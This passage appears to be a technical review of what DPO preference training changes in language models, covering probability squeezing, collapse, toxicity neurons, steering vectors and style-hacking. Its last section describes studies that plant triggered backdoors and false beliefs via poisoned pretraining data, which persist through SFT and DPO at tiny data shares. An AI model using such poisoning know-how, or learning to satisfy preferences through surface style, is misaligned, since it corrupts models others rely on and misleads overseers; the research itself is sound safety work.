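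If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, pushing down the third with a step of size 1 changes them to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second token loses about half its probability, although it was not rejected in the data. The most likely token gains 5.6 percentage points, far more than the 1 point the rejected token had at the start.

For a single token, Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the rejected token falls and that of the most likely other token rises. They describe the rest as trends, such as a stronger squeeze when the model is already confident and when the rejected token is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in off-policy DPO, where people or other models wrote the answers. The effect is more complicated with full answers and the upward push on the chosen one.

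Experiments tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets. DPO did not make the chosen answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of either, or unrelated sentences more likely. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position, given the chosen answer up to that point, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers had risen more slowly during SFT, from −130 to −90.

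This is worrying because the squeeze moves probability to tokens that were already the most likely, which can strengthen a bias from pretraining that the preference data doesn't cover. If the most likely answer is a good one, though, the effect is harmless or even useful.

Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeeze by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected answers were no longer unlikely. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the ordinary pipeline in 69% of comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why on-policy DPO often works better, since a model's own answers start out fairly probable. But on-policy data does not give complete protection, since the refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues were also the models'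 own.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to the downward push growing fastest in directions where the loss curves most steeply, and proposes an optimiser that dampens it. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that, later in training, the downward push may help DPO generalise better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts, so removing it altogether could make generalisation worse.

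### Ranking accuracy

The result for Zephyr-7B-DPO suggests that a lower loss doesn't guarantee correct rankings. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues measured it for open models trained with DPO or RLHF, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, and most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four of these models scored 19 to 59 percentage points below the median score that perfect training would have given them.

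Length explains part of the shortfall. Chosen answers are usually longer, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because more token probabilities are multiplied together. Without an adjustment for length, the four models scored only 40 to 42%. Some developers may also have trained on preferences unlike those in the test data. These factors don't fully explain the result, because Chen and colleagues' own DPO runs rarely corrected a wrong ranking even on the training pairs. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

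Higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers either. Chen and colleagues tracked Pythia-2.8B during DPO training and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers at each stage. Early on, ranking accuracy and the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred rose together. Once the parameters had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but the share fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers eventually damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

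### ECHO: collapse behind good rankings

*ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a model's rankings and answers can diverge. Most of its experiments do not use standard DPO. The main loss scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, and trains the model to rank several answers.

In the first experiment, Llama-2-7B was trained on lists of four driving decisions, ranked by how serious the physical consequences would be. On 600 new lists, the model gave the best decision the highest score 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write, it mostly repeated the meaningless token "textt". That token had gained 89% of the probability that other tokens lost during training. The same loss function led to collapse in 14 of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, although some needed up to six times as much training. Twelve collapsed onto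 a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash".

The cause is a shift in the final hidden state. At each position t in an answer, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues subtract the base model's hidden state from the trained model's and split the result into two parts:

$$\Delta h_t=\bar b+r_t$$

Here b̄ is the average shift over all positions and r_t is the rest. The average shift was nearly the same for different prompts and pointed in much the same direction for chosen and rejected answers. In four models that collapsed, b̄ lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7 nats. A loss that depends on the gap therefore does little to stop the shift from growing.

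The output layer turns b̄ into a fixed bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary. A token can become the most likely one once its bonus exceeds the lead that the base model gives its usual top token. This differs from squeezing, because the token that becomes most likely typically started 17 to 39 nats below the top token.

Two interventions support this account. Adding b̄ to an untrained copy of the base model made the junk token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of b̄'s effect from a collapsed model cut the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The repaired model wrote normal text but hadn't learned the format of the task.

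Standard DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. It produced a smaller shift of the same kind, which favoured no single token. The results differ because some losses keep widening the gap between the two answers for longer than others. With the usual settings, DPO's training signal has nearly vanished once the gap reaches about 0.3 nats per token. The figure is 2.4 for SimPO, a variant without a reference model, and 42 for the main loss in *ECHO*. Adding a reference model to the *ECHO* loss did not prevent collapse.

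The table gives results for Llama-2-7B trained on UltraFeedback pairs. A reward model compared each trained model's answers with the base model's. The base model ranked 60% of held-out pairs correctly.

| Loss and amount of training | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Repetitive or nearly empty answers | Preferred to the base model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, usual | 68% | 99% | 25% |
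| SimPO, usual | 67% | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, three times | 73% | 28% | 6% |
| DPO, usual | 63% | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times | 64% | 1% | 66% |

SimPO's answers at the usual amount of training rarely repeat themselves, but many are strings of unrelated words. These runs updated only a small set of added parameters. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trained all the parameters for three times as long, SimPO collapsed too. The resulting model ranked 76% of held-out pairs correctly, but 80% of its answers were degenerate.

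Across 17 training runs on Llama-2 (separate from the 17 base models), ranking accuracy and the reward model's preferences had a rank correlation of −0.78, or −0.79 with a second reward model. This shows that ranking accuracy is a poor way to choose between losses. Because the runs used several losses, it doesn't show that better ranking harms answers under DPO itself.

### What holds each method near its starting point

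DPO ties only the ratio between two answers' probabilities to the reference model. Its variants differ in what, if anything, keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that doesn't need pairs. Each answer is labelled good or bad, and the loss compares its change Δ with a threshold, the KL divergence between the trained and reference models. Training pushes Δ above the threshold for good answers and below it for bad ones, and the push weakens the further Δ is from the threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO performs as well as or better than DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also works without SFT if the pretrained model is good enough.

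SimPO compares the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and aims for a minimum gap between them. It has no reference model, so the only limits on how far the model moves are the shrinking gradient as the gap grows and the limits on training. Starting from an SFT model instead of a base model helped in the *ECHO* experiments. With the SimPO developers' settings, a reward model preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's on 63% of prompts, but this fell to 34% after three times as much training.

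ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) also has no reference model. It combines SFT on the chosen answers with a term that raises their odds relative to those of the rejected answers. The SFT term pushes up the probability of the chosen answers themselves, whatever probability the model gave them at the start.

DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives its loss, which in the present notation is

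$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta(x,y_w)-\Delta_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_\theta(x,y_w))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

In the earlier example, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the gap grew by 15. With λ = 3 the penalty is also 15, so the loss returns to 0.69 and widening the gap this way no longer lowers it. The penalty was not enough in a harder setting, when Li, Javanmardi and colleagues used DPO-Positive in their long runs on the driving lists. One rare token still received 81% of the lost probability.

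Anchored preference optimisation (APO) specifies separately whether each answer's probability should rise or fall. With r = βΔ, the APO-zero version has the loss −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l), which decreases as the chosen answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. The gradient for each answer shrinks as its probability moves away from the reference model's. A large fall in the rejected answer's probability can still outweigh a small fall in the chosen one's, but the loss is lower if the chosen answer's probability holds steady. Another version, APO-down, is for models that are already better than their training data. It lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more.

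| Method | Reference model? | What holds the model near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | An anchor on the ratio between two answers |
| KTO | Yes | A threshold for each answer's change, with a fading push |
| SimPO | No | Only the fading push and limited training |
| ORPO | No | Nothing direct; SFT supports the chosen answers |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | A penalty if the chosen answer falls |
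| APO | Yes | A separate direction and fading push for each answer |

None of the six methods directly controls the probabilities of answers that are missing from the training data. KTO's threshold does take the model's other answers into account, because it is based on an estimate of the model's divergence from the reference model, but KTO does not minimise that divergence.

### Suppressing an answer and choosing its replacement

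When DPO lowers the probability of one answer, that probability can move to any other answer. If the answer is an insult, the probability can go to a polite reply or to a different insult. To remove the model's tendency to insult, training has to lower the total probability of insults.

The design of the pairs affects which of these happens, but the advice on it seems to conflict. Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had a stronger model make small corrections to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, so that each pair differed in little besides quality. Of the four datasets they compared, this one gave the best results on a test of general ability. Both findings can hold, because similarly worded answers can have different hidden states, and a small correction may still change what matters. Conversely, two differently worded refusals give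 DPO no difference in safety to learn from.

DPO can also teach a model the wrong difference between two answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses simplified models in which DPO uses any feature that predicts the preferred answer, such as length or flattery, even if it has nothing to do with quality. If the polite replies in a dataset are mostly longer than the insults, the model may partly learn to write longer replies. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, but it can be reduced by adding pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with each answer marked as preferred half the time.

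Developers therefore have to sample new answers and check them to find out whether a tendency has become rarer, even on ordinary prompts. A falling loss or a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers is not evidence that it has. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's loss fell throughout the training that cut its refusal rate by more than half.

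## What changes inside the network when DPO makes a model less toxic?

Researchers can sample new answers to show that a model has become less toxic. The fourth test of removal concerns what remains inside the model, so to apply it they have to compare the network's internal activity before and after DPO. They have often used toxicity as the example in this work, partly because automatic classifiers can score it.

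### Neurons, probes and patching

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. Every token position has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the updates. The output layer turns that final vector into a score for every possible next token.

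Layers make two kinds of update. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single position. If h is the stream as it enters the MLP, the MLP adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(k_i\cdot h)$$

Here k_i is a key vector and v_i is its value vector, and together they form a neuron. The fixed function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks most negative ones to nearly zero. When the stream matches the key more closely, the activation m_i is larger and the layer adds more of v_i. GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in all. Newer models such as Llama compute m_i in a slightly more complicated way, but their MLPs still add up value vectors.

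Researchers can read a value vector as a list of words. Adding m_i v_i to the stream directly changes the score of a token z by

$$m_i\,\langle W_z,\,v_i\rangle$$

where W_z is the token's vector in the output layer. The tokens with the highest products are the ones the neuron promotes. This reading ignores the later layers, which may alter the effect.

A linear probe detects a concept in the residual stream as a whole. It is a direction u chosen so that u · h, where h is the stream's activation vector, is high for toxic text and low for other text. To find out which neurons affect the answers, researchers can use activation patching, in which they copy the DPO-trained model's activations for a group of neurons into the pretrained model. If this reduces the pretrained model's toxicity to that of the DPO-trained model, the changes in those neurons are enough to explain the effect.

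### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, introduced the view that DPO bypasses a toxic tendency without removing it. They studied GPT-2 medium, starting with a probe trained on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then selected the 128 value vectors that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Some of these vectors promote swear words, others sexual terms, and one promotes words such as "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

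To test whether these vectors affect toxicity, they had the model continue 1,199 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. An automatic classifier gave the continuations a toxicity score of 0.453. Subtracting the probe's direction from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the score to 0.245. Subtracting a single value vector, taken from layer 19, instead lowered it to 0.305.

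For DPO, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen answer was GPT-2's most likely continuation, and the rejected answer was one GPT-2 wrote while the probe was used to push its activations towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, with only a small loss of fluency. After DPO, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Holy" with "cow" instead of a swear word.

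DPO hardly changed the weights. Every weight vector, including the toxic keys and values, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons fired less on the same prompts, because DPO had shifted the residual stream that reached them. At layer 19, the shift was in much the same direction on each prompt, away from the region where the toxic keys respond.

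Lee and colleagues traced this offset to small changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset, but the function f lets them produce it anyway. In GPT-2, f gives a small negative number for most negative inputs, so a neuron that isn't firing still adds a little of its value vector with the sign reversed. Thousands of such neurons can together shift the stream while each one changes very little. The researchers suggest that DPO finds this solution because the KL penalty discourages large changes to the model. That remains a hypothesis, since the penalty applies to answer probabilities and not to the weights.

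In a last experiment, multiplying the key vectors of seven neurons in the DPO-trained model by 10 raised toxicity to 0.458, about its level before DPO, without reducing fluency. These were the neurons whose value vectors best matched the probe. GPT-2 after DPO fails the fourth test because it still contains parts that can produce toxic text on prompts that don't ask for it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the original tendency was still intact. In the equation above, multiplying a key by 10 doesn't change whether its product with the stream is positive. It makes the neuron fire about ten times as strongly where it was already firing (GPT-2 also has bias terms, omitted from the equation, which complicate this a little). The result shows that amplifying seven toxic neurons is enough to make the model toxic. A model that had learned what swear words mean but rarely used them might respond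 in the same way, and comparing the two models would help to distinguish these cases.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but not how much of the drop in toxicity this causes. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, measured the neurons' contribution by activation patching. They trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the same 24,576 pairs, with an extra KL term tuned to preserve fluency. In each pretrained model, they then set the toxic neurons' activations to the averages from the model after DPO and measured toxicity again. They used a different classifier from Lee and colleagues, so the two studies' scores aren't comparable.

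| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Pretrained model, 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Pretrained model, four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
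| Share of DPO's reduction | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The 256 neurons most aligned with the probe account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. A stricter definition counts only neurons that clearly promote toxic words. GPT-2 has 59 of these, and the other models have 3 to 14 each. They account for 0.4% to 20% of the effect. The original explanation works best for GPT-2, the model it was based on, and explains very little of the effect in Llama and Gemma.

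To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron adds to the stream in the toxic direction, which is m_i times the product of v_i and u. DPO had shifted activations throughout the network, so that between 52% and 58% of neurons added less in the toxic direction and the others added more. These opposing changes largely cancel out, and the drop in toxicity is the net result. The size of a neuron's activation shift had almost no correlation with how closely its value vector matched the probe, so DPO did not single out the toxic neurons.

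The neurons that added less toxicity after DPO fall into four groups, depending on whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. DPO lowered the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons that point away from it. In GPT-2, 90% of the neurons in the four groups had negative activations before DPO. In the larger models, each group contained between 20% and 30% of the neurons.

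According to the abstract, the combined effects of the four groups replicate DPO across models. The figures support this for GPT-2 and Mistral, where patching lowered toxicity more than DPO did. In Llama and Gemma, patching fell slightly short, achieving 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction. (An appendix gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, but the score after patching is lower than both.) Patching also made the text a little worse on a measure of overlap with real Wikipedia sentences.

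Part of this result is unsurprising given how the groups were defined. They contain only neurons whose toxic contribution fell, so patching them leaves out the neurons whose toxic contribution DPO increased. This is probably why patching can reduce toxicity more than DPO does. The definition also determines which way each group's activations shift. The value vectors barely changed, so a neuron that points towards toxicity can contribute less only if its activation falls. The number of neurons is more informative. The four groups hold about 57,000 neurons in GPT-2 and almost 240,000 in Llama.

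The groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers used three directions for GPT-2, roughly corresponding to strong swearing, mild insults and sexual terms, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another.

Yang and colleagues then tried to imitate DPO without training. In each pretrained model, they changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, raising or lowering each one depending on the direction of its value vector. Toxicity fell to DPO's level in Llama and below it in the other three models, though the models' output overlapped somewhat less with real text. A small, well-coordinated change is evidently enough to make a pretrained model much less toxic.

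They infer from this that the distance back is also small, and that minor disruptions anywhere in the network could reactivate harmful behaviour. This is plausible but goes beyond their experiments, which patched and edited pretrained models. They did not try to bring toxicity back in the larger models after DPO, so the direct evidence of reactivation comes from GPT-2.

### What small weight changes can show

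The two studies agree that DPO barely changes the weights, that its effect comes from small shifts in many places, and that the toxic value vectors from pretraining survive. Both conclude that DPO leaves the model capable of producing toxic text.

The survival of the vectors is a direct observation, but like any internal representation of toxicity, they say more about capability than about propensity.

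The small size of the weight changes is weaker evidence still, because small changes can have a large effect when they point the same way. If 10,000 neurons each add a vector of length 0.001 to the residual stream, their sum has length 10 when the vectors all point the same way, but only about 0.1 when their directions are random. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between the original and tuned weights also allows an angle of about 8 degrees, which can matter across a whole network. In GPT-2, changes of this size cut the toxicity score by more than half. The same caution applies to the sparse weight updates that reinforcement learning can produce.

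These two studies don't show how far the weights would have to move for a tendency to disappear. Neither compares DPO with a method more likely to remove the tendency, such as pretraining on filtered text. If a model pretrained on filtered text had weak toxic value vectors or none, their presence after DPO would be stronger evidence that DPO leaves the tendency in place.

### Changes that act mainly on unsafe inputs

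DPO might shift the residual stream on every prompt, or mainly on prompts that call for a different answer. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this for refusal, using an artificial language in which they controlled which inputs were unsafe. Each input combines an operation with something to apply it to, and only certain combinations are unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". The researchers first trained small transformers on the language and on following instructions in it. They then trained them to give an empty answer to unsafe inputs, using SFT, DPO or an unlearning method that directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

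They examined the change in the weights of an MLP's first layer:

$$\Delta W=W_{\mathrm{after}}-W_{\mathrm{before}}$$

DPO, unlearning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each produced a weight change, ΔW, that strongly affected unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on safe ones. The output of ΔW lay mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used. The network's representations of unsafe inputs therefore moved away from those of safe inputs and formed a separate cluster, which later layers could process differently. DPO and unlearning separated the two clusters more than SFT did.

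Jain and colleagues also replaced the weights with W_before + αΔW, where ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and varied α. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs. Raising it above 1 made the SFT model harder to mislead without hurting its performance on safe inputs, so SFT seems to have moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. After DPO or unlearning, the model's output was less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe input than it was after SFT.

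This resembles adding a detector to a model that otherwise works as before. When an unsafe input produced internal activity similar to that of a safe one, ΔW had little effect and the model carried out the operation. This is a particularly clear case of masking, because the underlying ability remains for any input the detector misses.

The results may not carry over to toxicity, which depends on the choice of words throughout an answer rather than on a single decision to refuse. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but for those models they compared the pretrained and chat versions, which differ by all of post-training. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of DPO.

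### The claim that DPO is a single steering vector

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO amounts to learning a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They call the result a "behavioral illusion", in which the model acts as if it held certain values without believing in them.

Their argument begins with the output layer. For two possible next tokens, y_w and y_l, the gap in log-probability is

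$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle h(x),\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

where h(x) is now the final hidden state. This holds because softmax subtracts the same normalising term from both scores, so the term cancels. To widen the gap, training moves h(x) along the difference between the two token vectors, as it did with "No" and "Never". Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO pushes hidden states in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt.

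The model tested was Llama-2-7B, trained with DPO on two public preference datasets. The interpolation experiment added a multiple λ of the difference between the token vectors to the pretrained model's hidden state, and the model then generated answers from that altered state. As λ rose, a judge model rated the answers as better aligned and toxicity fell, but past a moderate value of λ the answers became less relevant to what the user had asked.

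The inversion experiment started from the DPO-trained model and subtracted a multiple of the average shift between the pretrained model's hidden states and its own. The alignment scores fell steadily as the multiple grew, and with the full average subtracted the model behaved much like the pretrained one. The shifts on individual prompts were also very similar, and most had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average.

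These experiments suggest that DPO's effect on this model has a large shared component, and that someone with access to the hidden states could undo much of it. The broader claim has several problems.

The equation holds for any language model with a softmax output, before or after DPO, so it can't show anything special about DPO. It also covers only one pair of tokens. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) points out that the equation does not by itself imply a common direction across examples, because each pair of tokens has its own difference vector. "No" minus "Never" is one direction, and "thanks" minus a swear word is another. For longer answers, the equation is exact only at the first position where the two answers differ.

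A second problem is that Raina and colleagues equate two different vectors in their conclusion. The interpolation experiment, as they define it, uses the difference between token vectors, while the cosine similarities concern the average shift in hidden states. If the shifts on different prompts are alike, subtracting their average must bring the hidden states close to where they started, whatever the shifts represent. The inversion experiment therefore adds less to the cosine result than it seems to.

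A large common shift also does not necessarily separate good answers from bad ones. In the *ECHO* experiments, for example, the average shift hardly changed the gap between chosen and rejected answers. At a cosine similarity of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies in other directions, and that part may be where the model responds to the particular prompt.

The size of the shift can also vary from prompt to prompt, and Raina and colleagues' formula allows for this. If the shift is large on unsafe inputs and close to zero on safe ones, as in the artificial language, the network has to distinguish the two kinds of input, which a fixed vector can't do.

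### How far one direction goes

Removing a single direction can achieve much of DPO's reduction in toxicity. Yang and colleagues also subtracted the probe's direction from the last layer of each pretrained model, as strongly as they could without harming fluency too much. This achieved 94% of DPO's reduction in Gemma, 70% in GPT-2, 63% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

General preferences are harder to reduce to one direction. *DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO with a single fixed direction, calculated from the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback, and with its own method, which edits different internal features depending on the prompt. All three started from the same SFT models. The scores come from MT-Bench, where a judge model marks conversations out of 10.

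| Model | SFT model | One fixed direction | Prompt-dependent edits | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 4.32 | 4.39 | 4.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 4.36 | 5.02 | 5.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 4.48 | 4.86 | 5.52 |

The fixed direction gave about nine tenths of DPO's improvement in the smallest model, a quarter in Qwen and none in the larger Gemma. Edits that depend on the prompt did better in all three. The direction came from the preference data and not from DPO's own shift, so a better fixed direction may exist. On a second benchmark, AlpacaEval, DPO scored below the SFT model for both sizes of Gemma, so DPO is a less reliable standard there.

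*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) also found that fixed steering vectors fit preference data worse than an adapter that responds to each input. Its best linear probe for telling chosen answers from rejected ones in Gemma-2-2B was right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A toxicity probe is right more than 90% of the time. A preference between two ordinary answers seems to have no representation as simple as the one for toxicity.

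The change inside the network also depends on which tendency is being altered. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train a small add-on that steers a model towards any concept a user names. Across 150 concepts and six models, they compared the average shift it produced with the direction found by a standard steering method. The two matched well for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, but less well for concepts that depend on context, such as how to frame an argument. A different fixed direction might still work for those concepts, but the result suggests that toxicity, which depends heavily on word choice, is one of the easier cases. A habit such as flattering the user or choosing misaligned actions may need a more complicated change.

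### Behaviour and belief

Raina and colleagues say that DPO teaches models what to say and not what to believe. They measured only behaviour, using judge ratings, toxicity scores, overlap with reference answers and agreement with recorded preferences. To support a claim about belief, they would need to separately measure what the model represents as true or good, and show that DPO changed the answers without changing those representations.

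Being able to reverse DPO doesn't show that the model learned nothing from it. Subtracting the change in the weights exactly undoes any training, including pretraining, and models clearly learn from pretraining. The amount of information needed to reverse the training is a better measure of how fragile it is. If one vector is enough to undo most of DPO's effect, anyone who can edit the model's internal activity can easily do so. The training would then be fragile whether or not language models have beliefs.

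### Style in ordinary preference data

The pairs used for GPT-2 and the larger toxicity models were unusual because the rejected answers were toxic by design. In ordinary preference data, the two answers differ in many ways. Researchers can examine those differences with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as flattery or computer code.

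Ferrao and colleagues froze two Gemma-2 models and trained an adapter that could only turn features up or down at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO rather than DPO. A language model labelled some features as related to style, such as punctuation and list formatting, and others as related to alignment, such as honesty and safety. In the 2B model, the adapter raised the share of active features related to style by 155% and lowered the share related to alignment by 44%. The changes were larger in the 9B model.

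Ferrao and colleagues then switched off the adapter's control over each type of feature to see which it relied on. In the 2B model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 when the adapter couldn't control the style features, but only to 2.63 when it couldn't control the alignment features. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without control of the style features and to 2.67 without control of the alignment features. The adapter had mostly learned to satisfy the recorded preferences through presentation, which they call "style-hacking".

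However, the adapter made the 9B model's answers much worse, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 35% to 0.2%. A new adapter without access to style features reached only 5.6%. SimPO also ruined Llama-2-7B's answers in the *ECHO* experiments. The feature analysis therefore shows which features make this loss easy to lower, but a DPO run that keeps its answers coherent may rely on a different mixture of features.

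Wedgwood and colleagues reached a related result without training on a preference loss. They calculated which features were more active in UltraFeedback's chosen answers than in its rejected ones. For Gemma-2-9B, they had a language model label the 50 features with the largest differences in each direction.

| Type of feature | More active in rejected answers | More active in chosen answers | Random sample |
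|---|---|---|---|
| Managing the conversation | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Subject matter | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Features for managing the conversation include those for filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification. This analysis gave little weight to formatting, unlike the adapter. Only one feature directly concerned safety. It responds to questions or statements about illegal or harmful activities and was the second strongest of the features more active in rejected answers. Nobody systematically checked the feature labels by hand. The analysis also describes the preference data, not the changes DPO makes to a model trained on that data.

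Both studies suggest that ordinary preference data teaches a model mostly about the manner of an answer. If few pairs differ in toxicity, DPO puts little direct pressure on a toxic tendency, just as it leaves a model's tendency to call a nurse "she" alone when raters don't care about the pronoun. The experiments on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Mistral gave DPO a better chance of removing the toxic tendency, because every pair targeted toxicity. Even so, the value vectors that promote toxic words were still there afterwards in all four models.

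## Do hidden behaviours planted in pretraining data survive DPO?

The toxicity experiments lacked a comparison model that had never learned the tendency. Researchers can get this comparison by planting a behaviour themselves. They train one model on a corpus with added documents that teach an odd behaviour, train another on the original corpus, and put both through the same post-training. Any difference that remains comes from the planted documents, apart from random variation between runs.

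Most planted behaviours are backdoors, which appear only when a particular trigger is in the prompt. Security researchers study them because an attacker could plant one by posting documents online that developers later collect for training. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes experiments with planted behaviours as controlled studies of how much altered data it takes to make a targeted change in a model.

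The same control helps in studying DPO. An experimenter who plants a behaviour knows which documents taught it and how many there were, whereas nobody can list the documents that made GPT-2 toxic. The planted behaviour can also be so strange that an ordinary model never shows it, in which case even a low rate after DPO is evidence that it survived.

### Four behaviours in models of five sizes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to follow planted behaviours from pretraining through SFT and DPO. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Planted documents, inserted at random positions, made up 0.1% of the tokens. They trained a separate set of models for each behaviour and a control set without planted documents.

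For SFT, they used a public collection of assistant conversations and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference dataset, after filtering out unsafe answers. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that a second language model rates as very improbable text | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
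| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Share of the prompt that the answer reproduces | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of answers that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No consistent difference from the control |
| Favouring one product, or a false fact | No | Which of two opposite answers the model makes more probable | Persisted |

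Zhang and colleagues tested the models after SFT and again after DPO. The gibberish behaviour survived both. They attribute the loss of harmful compliance to safety training as a whole rather than to DPO specifically. They give only a few sample answers from the base models, because the planted behaviours took the form of conversations, which a base model can't reliably hold. The experiment therefore shows which behaviours remained at the end, but not how much post-training weakened them.

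Model size clearly affected only one behaviour, repeating the prompt. Zhang and colleagues compared the trigger with a handwritten prompt designed to extract the same text from control models. The trigger did slightly worse at 604 million parameters and better in models above 1 billion.

Without the trigger, the gibberish models wrote text as fluent as the control's, so tests on ordinary prompts would have found nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with fewer planted documents. Planting 0.01% of the pretraining data worked about as well as planting 0.1%, and the behaviour still clearly persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens in 100 billion.

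The false beliefs are the closest of the four to an ordinary tendency, since they need no trigger. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. The planted documents contained answers to 40 versions of each question, and the test used ten other versions. Because the test compares the probabilities of two prepared answers, it doesn't measure how often a model would write the false one. In one published example, however, the 7B model wrote after DPO that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

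### Rates before and after DPO

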